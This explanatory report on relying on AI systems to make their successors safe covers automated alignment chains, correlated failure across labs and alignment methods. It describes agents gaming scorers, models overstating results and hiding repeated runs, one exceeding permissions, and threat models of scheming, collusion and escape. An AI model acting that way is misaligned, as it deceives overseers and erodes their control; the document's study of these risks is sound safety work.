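The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, is dated 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test inspired by the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task, which may lead it to exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way outside tests. But a failure outside tests would be harder to catch, because Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring.

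In OpenAI's favour, a threshold is meant to get safeguards built, and a short pause is enough if the safeguards work. The company used its four weeks to tighten its research environment, extend its monitoring and keep the most dangerous features from most users. But most of these were security measures that engineers already knew how to build. If the warning had been that a model was deceiving its overseers, OpenAI might have needed a research breakthrough, which cannot be scheduled.

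OpenAI also had to repeat the exercise quickly, publishing its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after Astra's. It had again tested for Critical cyber capabilities, and also for the High level of AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would.

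## Can AI systems be relied on to make their successors safe?

When only weeks or months separate one model from the next, people can't do all the safety work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all expect AI to do a growing share of it. A model that a company trusts today helps train, test and oversee the next one, which later does the same for its successor.

OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, which includes "defending against other models." It is also building automated tests in which its models attack its research environment to look for weak points.

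Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". One purpose is to make sure that no person or AI model has manipulated a model's training. By the same date, Anthropic wants a system that can investigate cyberattacks with little or no human help.

Google DeepMind is less committed to automating safety research. Shah and colleagues write that their approach "may involve AI taking on more tasks involved in AI safety" if research accelerates. They think the approach could be adapted to produce an automated safety researcher, though they didn't design it mainly for that. As one way to oversee a new system, they suggest using the previous generation, once aligned, as the judge.

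Researchers at AISI describe the general plan as a chain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets out one version. People first confirm that a model called Agent 0 isn't *scheming*, meaning secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own. Agent 0 and human researchers then work out how to align Agent 1 and estimate the chance that it is scheming. If the chance is low enough, Agent 1 joins the research and helps to assess Agent 2. People do less of the research at each step. The hope is that each model will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can align it. The chain therefore also depends on gradual progress.

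### What each link needs

An older model can be relied on to make its successor safe if it is good at safety research, makes an honest effort, and produces work that people or weaker models can check.

Incompetence is the least dangerous problem. If Agent 3 can't find a way to align Agent 4, the company will probably know it has no solution and can stop. Dishonesty is worse, because a scheming model could sabotage the research while appearing to help. Work that nobody can check is dangerous even when the model is honest, because everyone involved may believe that the next model is safe when it isn't.

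Errors also accumulate. Suppose each aligned model has a 98% chance of aligning its successor, and if one model is misaligned, all later ones are too. The chance that ten successors in a row are all aligned is 0.98^10, or about 82%. For twenty it is about 67%. At the pace of OpenAI's last two major releases, ten successors would take about two years.

If a check at every link catches nine failures out of ten, the chance of an undetected failure falls from 2% to 0.2% per link, and all ten links hold about 98% of the time. But if the checker is a model trained on much the same data as the model it checks, the two may share a blind spot. If three quarters of the failures fall in that blind spot, the checker catches only nine tenths of the remaining quarter. The chance of an undetected failure is then 1.55% per link, and all ten hold about 86% of the time. The shared blind spot removes about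 three quarters of the benefit of checking.

The 98% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the reliability of a real link. The calculation also assumes that links fail for unrelated reasons and that nothing repairs a bad one. A more capable model might detect a flaw that its predecessor missed, provided it is still aligned. It might also be better at finding situations in which its successor misbehaves, which would make later links more reliable. But each new model is harder for people to supervise, which lowers reliability.

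### Experiments on automated safety research

The best-known experiment gave AI agents a small version of the chain's central problem, in which a weak teacher has to train a stronger student. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a way to train the student on the teacher's unreliable answers so that it did as well as if it had learned from correct ones. The researchers measured how much the agents closed the gap between the teacher's score and the score of a student trained on correct answers. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a student that scores 70% has closed half the gap.

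The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% of it in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents' methods didn't always work on other problems or models. The best one also succeeded on mathematics and programming problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method badly. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models the agents worked with.

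The agents cheated too, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring any number of times, so they worked out the correct ones by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. After the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ways to cheat.

A later experiment used real alignment problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten of them, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions. For each attempt, an agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on several public tests. On all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on one more test,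 which the researchers had kept hidden.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents did better than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and conclude only that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. That would still be very useful, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150.

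The same study includes the closest thing so far to a real case of an AI system making its successor safe. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples, and with it the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

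That is an impressive result for one weekend's work by a weaker model. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65% probably overstates how well it did. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the good behaviour would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable. They also worry that safety research will fall behind as the problems get harder. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour, but some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only when a model has been working for days.

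Agents do less well when no test can score their work. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments. Training with grades from an expert model produced the largest improvement. A weaker grader still helped, but it achieved only 39% of that improvement, and only 8% in a second setting with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

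### Can the models do research without a scoreboard?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested whether models can handle the less structured parts of research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised AI chips to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, adjusted for how slow its method was, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved none.

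Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their written reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 called the repeats "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which made the models' help less useful.

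Epoch also gives models tasks from its own work and grades them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their answer-length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An automated safety researcher that made the same mistake while testing for a dangerous ability might report that the ability was absent.

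In the next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of the newest models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

These are failures of judgement, and a safety researcher needs judgement at least as much as technical skill. But Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% within about a month, so a plan that relies on models being poor researchers, or on people always being better ones, may soon be out of date. More skill alone wouldn't prevent the misleading reports that Owen and Bye found, because the models already knew the reports were misleading.

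### Judges that resemble the models they judge

A company can ask a second model to check the first, but the check helps little if both make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models are, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them if their mistakes are unrelated, because both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, they are halfway between chance and complete agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

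Goel and colleagues found that models judging other models' answers gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for differences in ability. In a separate experiment, weaker models trained stronger ones, and the stronger models gained more when the two models were less alike.

Two results from 2026 fit this pattern, though neither repeats the experiment. In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, systems that rated their own work mostly gave it high marks even when they had failed, and a separate specialised model was better at telling success from failure. In Epoch's November tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

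A different judge can still be too weak to catch a model's errors. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases in which a strong model is confidently wrong about something its weak supervisor is unsure about. Of the warning signs it compares, variability in the strong model's predictions was most closely linked to these errors, so an overseer may at least know which sign to watch.

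Similarity also affects how much trust to put in reports of cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, as Fable 5 and Sol did in Epoch's test. But the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cheating were all copies of Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 tends to excuse its own shortcuts, the true rate is higher than 2.4%.

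### The case for using AI anyway

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the best-known case for the premise in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the other, AI improves safety research, risk assessment and people's ability to restrain AI development. The aim is for the second loop to keep up with the first. He hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when models are capable enough to strengthen these protections greatly but not yet capable enough to overpower them.

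Refusing AI's help with safety research would also be dangerous. If AI did most of a company's capabilities research while people did the safety research unaided, the safety team would fall further behind with every model.

The argument also assumes that checking work is easier than producing it. A good method may take months to find but only an afternoon to test. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent thinking of them. Chen and colleagues made checking even easier by requiring each agent to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

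This argument is strong for work that has a clear measure of success, but a company also has to decide what to measure and whether a good score means the next model is safe. Wen and colleagues themselves expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify.

### Safety work that is convincing and wrong

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the chain could fail even if no model in it is scheming. Some research tasks, such as deciding what a test result implies about a model's behaviour in the real world, have no clear criteria for success, and people make consistent errors when judging them. A model that learns from human approval will learn to produce work that people approve of, even where their judgement is wrong, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

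Human researchers make mistakes of this kind as well. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they changed their minds only after decisive experiments and a new theory. They could be wrong for decades without causing a disaster, but a company that wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

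Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI's errors could be harder to catch than people's. Models may make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a human reviewer, such as giving a file a name that reveals the test to the model being tested. They produce far more work than people can read carefully, and people may eventually be unable to understand some of their arguments. Copies of one model also share the same training, so a hundred papers by them may all contain the same error.

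Even properly done experiments can add up to a false conclusion if they all rely on the same wrong theory. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each double the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers are uninformative. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher.

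Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train models on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or break a hard judgement into simpler questions, for instance by having models debate each other. Neither remedy yet works well when pieces of evidence rest on the same hidden assumptions.

Their objection is weakest for the work agents have done best, such as reducing a known fault that several tests can measure, and strongest for the final judgement that a new model is safe enough to use. A company could therefore have AI run the experiments and leave that judgement to people, which is roughly what happens now. But those people would be judging a growing body of evidence that AI had produced, selected and summarised, and they would be under pressure to decide before the next model was ready.

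Researchers could test how well people cope with this using an exercise that Bowkis and colleagues propose. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI's help. The share of errors the second team misses would be a first measurement of how reliable a link in the chain is.

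## When does shared failure raise the total risk, and when does it lower it?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all plan to use trusted models to help make later ones safe, so one flaw in that idea could make all three plans fail together. That might be better or worse than three unrelated flaws, depending on whether one failed plan is enough to cause a catastrophe or whether companies whose plans still worked could contain the damage.

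### Three plans that each fail one time in ten

Suppose three companies each have a safety plan with a 10% chance of failing. The figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real one.

If three plans each have a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9^3 = 27.1%, and the chance that all three fail is 0.1^3 = 0.1%. If the failures are perfectly correlated, either all three plans work or all three fail, so both chances are 10%.

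The real situation is probably between these extremes. Suppose all three plans rely on a premise that has a 5% chance of being false, and all three fail if it is. If the premise is true, each plan still has a chance, q, of failing independently for its own reasons. To keep each plan's total chance of failure at 10%, we need 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q is about 5.3%. The chance that no plan fails is 0.95 × (1 − q)^3 = 80.8%, so the chance that at least one fails is 19.2%. The chance that all three fail is 0.05 + 0.95q^3 = 5.0%.

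For n plans that each fail with probability p and share a premise that is false with probability s, the formulas are:

- q = (p − s) / (1 − s)
- chance that at least one fails = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)^n
- chance that all fail = s + (1 − s)q^n

Setting s to zero gives independence, and setting s equal to p gives perfect correlation.

| Failures | No plan fails | One fails | Two fail | All three fail |
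|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| One shared premise | 80.8% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| Perfectly correlated | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The average number of failed plans is 0.3 in every row, but correlation raises both the chance that no plan fails and the chance that all three do. Perfect correlation therefore cuts the risk of catastrophe from 27.1% to 10% if one failed plan is enough to cause it, but raises the risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, if all three must fail.

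Most real cases would fall between these two as well. Let c be the chance that the companies whose plans work can contain the damage from the plans that fail. The risk of catastrophe is then the chance that all the plans fail, plus (1 − c) times the chance that some but not all fail.

| Chance of containment | Independent | One shared premise | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |
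| 50% | 13.6% | 12.1% | 10% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

With three companies, independent plans are safer than perfectly correlated ones if the chance of containing a failure is above about 63%. With ten companies, the threshold rises to about 85%, because ten independent plans offer many more chances for something to go wrong. But if one company's plan failed, the other nine might be better at containing the failure than two would be.

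The calculations so far assume that each plan fails 10% of the time, but a company that makes its methods more or less like its rivals' will probably change its failure rate too. If one failure is enough, three companies could share a method that fails 27% of the time and be no worse off than with three independent methods that each fail 10% of the time. If all three have to fail, the shared method could fail at most once in a thousand times to be as safe as the three independent ones.

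### When one failure is enough

For biological weapons, one failed plan may well be enough to enable an attack, because an attacker can use whichever company's model helps. The other companies' models might help design a vaccine, but only after an outbreak has begun.

If so, it is fortunate that the companies build AI in much the same way. They all train large neural networks on much of the internet's text, and mostly start from the same basic design, the transformer. If four companies used four different methods, any one of those methods could be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas if they share a method, only that one has to be safe enough. A company that departs from the common method therefore adds more risk than one that keeps to it, even if its method is no worse. Secrecy adds risk too, because companies that can't see each other's research are more likely to adopt different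 methods.

A common design also lets safety researchers concentrate on it. What they learn from one company's transformer will often apply to the others, but they would learn much less from it about a system built on different principles. This could matter more than the correlation. If concentrated research cut the failure rate from 10% to 5%, three identical plans would be safer than three independent plans that each failed 10% of the time, unless the companies had a better than 82% chance of containing a failure.

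This argument counts only the risks of a new method, but a company that tries one may find that it is safer, and the others can then copy it. Similar companies can also run into the same problem before any of them has time to learn from it. But if one fails well before the others and does limited damage, similarity helps again, because the others know that the warning applies to them.

### When other companies could help

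If a misaligned model tried to escape human control, other companies with well-behaved models of similar ability could use them to hunt for copies of it, repair the software flaws it was exploiting and defend the computers it needed. But there are good reasons to expect that if one company's model is misaligned, the others' will be too.

Most of these reasons are economic. Training a frontier model costs far more than running one, so most organisations will use copies of someone else's model. A failed training run is so expensive that even direct competitors will prefer methods that have already worked. When a company uses its current model to help build the next, the new model is likely to inherit whatever was right or wrong with the old one. Reckless newcomers will appear as costs fall, but by then the leading models should be far ahead of theirs.

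If this is right, well-behaved and misaligned models will rarely exist at the same time, and nobody will have a trustworthy model to use against a rogue one. Early warnings would also be less common. A misaligned model that expected a very different model to replace it might act too soon and get caught, but several with similar aims could safely wait and act together. Almost everything would then depend on whether the first very capable model was aligned, even if progress was slow and many companies were competing.

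The argument is weakest where it infers similar behaviour from similar methods. Companies can use the same algorithms but different data in the later stages of training, and those stages may determine how a model behaves. One reply is that once a model can do almost any task, later training mostly selects which task it does and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. That may be true, but the fact that two models are both transformers doesn't establish it.

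Misaligned models might not cooperate even if they are similar, since people have very similar brains and still fight wars. An early misaligned model might be too clumsy to hide its aims, or researchers might expose it in the laboratory. Similarity between models wouldn't prevent either kind of warning.

The point about newcomers is much stronger for takeovers than for weapons. To take over, a model has to be stronger than whatever resists it, so a model two years behind the best may pose little threat. But a model that can help somebody make a pathogen remains dangerous no matter how good other models become. Similarity between companies could therefore reduce the risk of an engineered epidemic while increasing the risk that people lose control of AI.

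### Premises and backups within one plan

A single company's plan contains premises that must all be true and backup safeguards of which only one has to work. Correlation between failures makes it more likely that all the premises hold, but also that all the backups fail.

Suppose a plan works only if tests detect the danger, AI progress leaves time to respond, AI overseers are reliable and managers heed warnings. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, all four are true 0.9^4 = 65.6% of the time. That chance is higher if a common cause tends to make them true or false together. Suppose another plan has four backup safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and needs only one of them to work.

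| Failures | Plan that needs all four premises fails | Plan that needs one of four backups fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34.4% | 0.01% |
| Common cause, 5% chance | 23.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 10% |

Multiplying the premises' probabilities together as though they were independent may give an estimate that is too pessimistic about the plan, and doing the same with the backups may give one that is too optimistic by a much larger factor. The premises could also all hold less often than independence implies. If no two were ever false at the same time, all four would hold only 60% of the time.

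The 10% failure rate for a whole plan is also demanding, because a plan with four independent premises would reach it only if each premise had about a 97.4% chance of being true.

Real plans combine both arrangements. Monitoring is a backup for testing, because either can reveal a dangerous model, but neither helps unless the company acts on the result. A plan can therefore include several ways to detect a dangerous model but no backup if a manager ignores the warning.

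### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers tried to get the benefit of independent backups through *N-version programming*, in which several people each write a program to the same specification and the computer accepts the answer that most of the programs give. The idea dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), and people have begun experimenting with it again now that AI has made programs much cheaper to write. It works very well if the programs fail independently.

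*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases, with a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from all of them.

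Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when fewer than one would be expected, and eight failed together on two cases.

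About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. Working at different universities didn't prevent shared failures, since programs from both failed on the same cases. The student with the most professional experience of such systems made several of the common mistakes.

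The experiment covered one small task, and the longest program had about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

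Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how people who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. For any input, let h be the share of programmers whose program would get it wrong. The average of h over all inputs is the chance that one randomly chosen program fails. The chance that two such programs both fail is the average of h^2, which equals:

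(average of h)^2 + variance of h

If failures were independent, there would be only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and in practice some inputs are harder than others.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both coins land tails together 0.5 × 0.4^2 + 0.5 × 0.6^2 = 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% they would if they were independent.

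The effect can be much larger for reliable systems. In one of their hypothetical cases, a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and the designers want a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but 17 are needed when some inputs are harder than others. If most programmers would get a certain input wrong, adding more programs to the vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

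Deliberate differences can reduce shared failure more than separation does. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs written by different methods and showed that, in principle, such programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the coin example, suppose the second coin has the opposite tendencies, landing tails 60% of the time when the first lands tails 40% of the time. Both coins then land tails together only 24% of the time.

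AI companies could therefore fail together even if they cut all contact with one another, because some dangers may be hard for everyone to detect. A model that recognises when it is being tested is a likely example.

### The fraction that nuclear engineers measure

Nuclear engineers include shared failures in their safety calculations. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 reactor safety study. The simplest method is the *beta-factor model*, in which beta is the fraction of each component's failures that come from a common cause. Its central assumption, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, is that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs.

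The example of three plans with one shared premise is the same model with a beta of 50%, because the premise accounts for five of each plan's ten percentage points of risk. Even with a beta of 5%, all three plans fail about 0.6% of the time, six times the rate if they were independent. The chance that at least one fails falls only from 27.1% to 26.4%, so a company that looked only at how often individual plans failed would hardly notice the difference.

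As backups are added, the common cause accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. If 5% of each safeguard's failures came from a common cause (a beta of 5%), the figure would be about one in 200, and adding more safeguards with the same weakness couldn't reduce it.

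The model is crude because a common cause may disable only some of the components. The NRC's *Handbook Vol. 1*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also covers more detailed models and how to estimate their parameters. Reactor engineers have decades of records of failed pumps and valves, but AI companies have no such record of failed safety plans, and collecting one would be too dangerous.

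Companies also can't establish independence by testing if the failures have to be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence for failures that rare, and that the other arguments for it aren't strong enough to replace experiments. A company that claims a tiny chance of joint failure has therefore probably assumed most of the independence its claim requires.

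### Why careful banks became alike

Banks are a closer parallel to competing AI companies, because nobody designed them as backups for one another. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) uses a very simple model to show how each bank can become safer while the chance that they all fail rises.

Suppose there are three banks and three unrelated kinds of asset, and each asset has a 1% chance of losing enough value to ruin a bank that owns nothing else. If each bank owns a different asset, each has a 1% chance of failing, and the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If each bank instead spreads its money equally over the three assets, its chance of failing drops to about 4.5 in a million, by Haldane and May's formula. But the banks are now identical, so if one fails, they all do, and the chance that all three fail is about 4.5 times as high as before.

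That change benefits each bank and its customers. It also benefits the public if one bank's failure would be enough to wreck the economy, because the chance that at least one bank fails drops from about 3% to almost nothing. The public is worse off only if the economy can survive the failure of one bank but not of all three. The assets in the model are also unrelated, whereas in a financial crisis the prices of many assets fall together.

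Before the crisis that began in 2007, banks had come to rely on similar sources of money and own similar investments. They also managed risk with the same "value-at-risk" models, which estimate how much a bank could lose under given conditions. Haldane and May write that "homogeneity bred fragility" and suggest that regulators should pay more attention to diversity in banks' investments, business models and ways of managing risk.

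Banks have too little reason to provide that diversity themselves. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* points out that governments are likely to rescue banks that fail together, and that a bank that becomes more like the others ignores the extra risk this creates for the other banks. AI companies can't count on a rescue from a catastrophe, but a safety team that follows industry practice is easier to defend after an accident than one that tried something unusual.

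Common rules can also spread a mistake. Romano (2019) argues that when internationally harmonised regulation leads banks to adopt a strategy that goes badly wrong, the damage spreads around the world instead of staying in one regulator's territory. Common standards for AI safety carry a similar risk, though they also prevent many ordinary failures at careless companies.

AI companies copy one another's safety measures because doing so makes each company safer, which is much the same reason that banks diversified. The banks' experience is a reason to be suspicious when every company uses the same method to estimate how much risk remains, but not a reason to stop copying good safeguards.

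### How automated research could strain every plan at once

The companies' own documents suggest that AI that speeds up AI research is a likely cause of shared failure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework warns that a major acceleration could produce new capabilities and risks faster than the company's current oversight can identify and handle them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic raise related concerns, and all three companies have thresholds for automated research. Dung and Mai list extreme or sudden growth in capabilities among the conditions that could cause several alignment methods to fail.

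Detection of dangerous abilities would probably suffer early. Models are still poor at designing new tests, so people have to do much of that work. If models improve several times faster but people write tests at the usual speed, the tests will miss more of the models' dangerous abilities.

The company would also have less time to respond. An unclear result that once justified two months of investigation would need an answer before the next model arrived, perhaps in two weeks. Managers could pause the work until they had one, but a month's delay would put the company further behind its rivals than it once did.

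The company could save time by giving AI models more of the safety work, but it would be relying on the outdated tests to show that those models were trustworthy. If the tests had missed a fault in one model, that model would help decide whether the next one was safe.

When automation is slower, each of these protections can partly make up for weakness in the others. Staff with enough time can check evidence that an AI system has summarised. A company with good tests can stop before it runs short of time, and one with reliable AI researchers can produce better tests quickly. Rapid automation weakens all three at once, so a company would lose its backups when it needed them.

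Rapid automation of research could also make several companies' plans more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose there is a 20% chance of rapid automation, and each of the three plans fails 30% of the time if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Each plan's overall failure rate is still 10%, but rapid automation makes each plan six times as likely to fail. If the plans fail independently once the pace of research is known, it also raises the chance that all three fail from about 0.01% to 2.7%, a 216-fold increase. A good safety record from a slower period would be weak evidence that the plans would work in a faster one.

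Rapid automation could also make failures harder to contain. The first company to automate its research might pull far ahead of the others. If its model then escaped control, the other companies would have to fight it with weaker ones. In the example, with a 90% chance of containment, the risk of catastrophe is about 1.4% in the slower world and 9% in the faster one. If rapid automation also cut the chance of containment to 50%, the risk in the faster world would be about 34%.

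Automation would speed up safety research too, as Shah and colleagues point out, but some parts will be hard to speed up. Staff still have to understand the evidence, directors have to agree on a decision, and governments have to react. The companies have an advantage over the banks because they already expect this trigger and control much of it. A company that slowed its own automated research would give its testers time to catch up and its staff more time to check the AI systems they rely on.

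## Do the main alignment methods share failure conditions?

Alignment methods can back one another up only if they fail under different conditions. Dung and Mai compared seven methods from published research against seven conditions in which a method might fail, and worked out which conditions threaten which methods.

### The seven methods

Most frontier models go through the same training sequence. A model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text. This stage, *pretraining*, gives it most of its abilities. Staff then train it on examples of good answers, and after that by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a judge prefers. Three of the seven methods supply the examples or judgements for these later stages:

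- Human feedback: people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards the answers that the second model rates highly.
- AI feedback: an AI system does the rating, guided by a set of principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor teaches a more capable model, in the hope that the student will grasp what the supervisor meant and not copy its mistakes.

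The other four are less common in today's products:

- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. This assumes that it is easier to argue for a truth than for a falsehood.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that go with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them.
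- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weak AI systems, trains those systems to do the whole task, and repeats the process with harder tasks.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions, with a stated degree of uncertainty, but doesn't pursue goals in the world.

### What could make them fail

Dung and Mai chose conditions that might affect many methods at once:

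- High safety tax: a *safety tax* is whatever a developer gives up for safety, usually some of the model's performance. Companies may refuse to use a method that costs too much.
- Extreme or sudden capability gains: a method may work only up to a certain level of ability, or only if each model is not much more capable than the last.
- Early deception: a model starts pretending to share its developers' aims while they are still training it.
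- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people instead.
- Emergent misalignment: training on something narrow causes bad behaviour in general. In the original experiments, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to misbehave on unrelated subjects.
- Hard checking: judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in situations like those in its training but badly elsewhere.

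The table groups Dung and Mai's marks by condition.

| Condition | Methods at risk | Unclear | Methods not at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High safety tax | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Extreme or sudden capability gains | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI | Representation engineering, iterated amplification |
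| Early deception | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None | Debate, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Collusion | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI | Human feedback, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| Emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
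| Hard checking | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Dangerous generalisation | All except Scientist AI | None | Scientist AI |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same mark for every condition. Human feedback differs from them only on collusion, because people judge the answers. A company that adds AI feedback to human feedback therefore gets no new protection against any of the five conditions that threaten human feedback. Dung and Mai attribute this to the common training sequence. All three methods start from a pretrained model, with whatever tendencies it has already picked up, and need a judge who can recognise a good answer.

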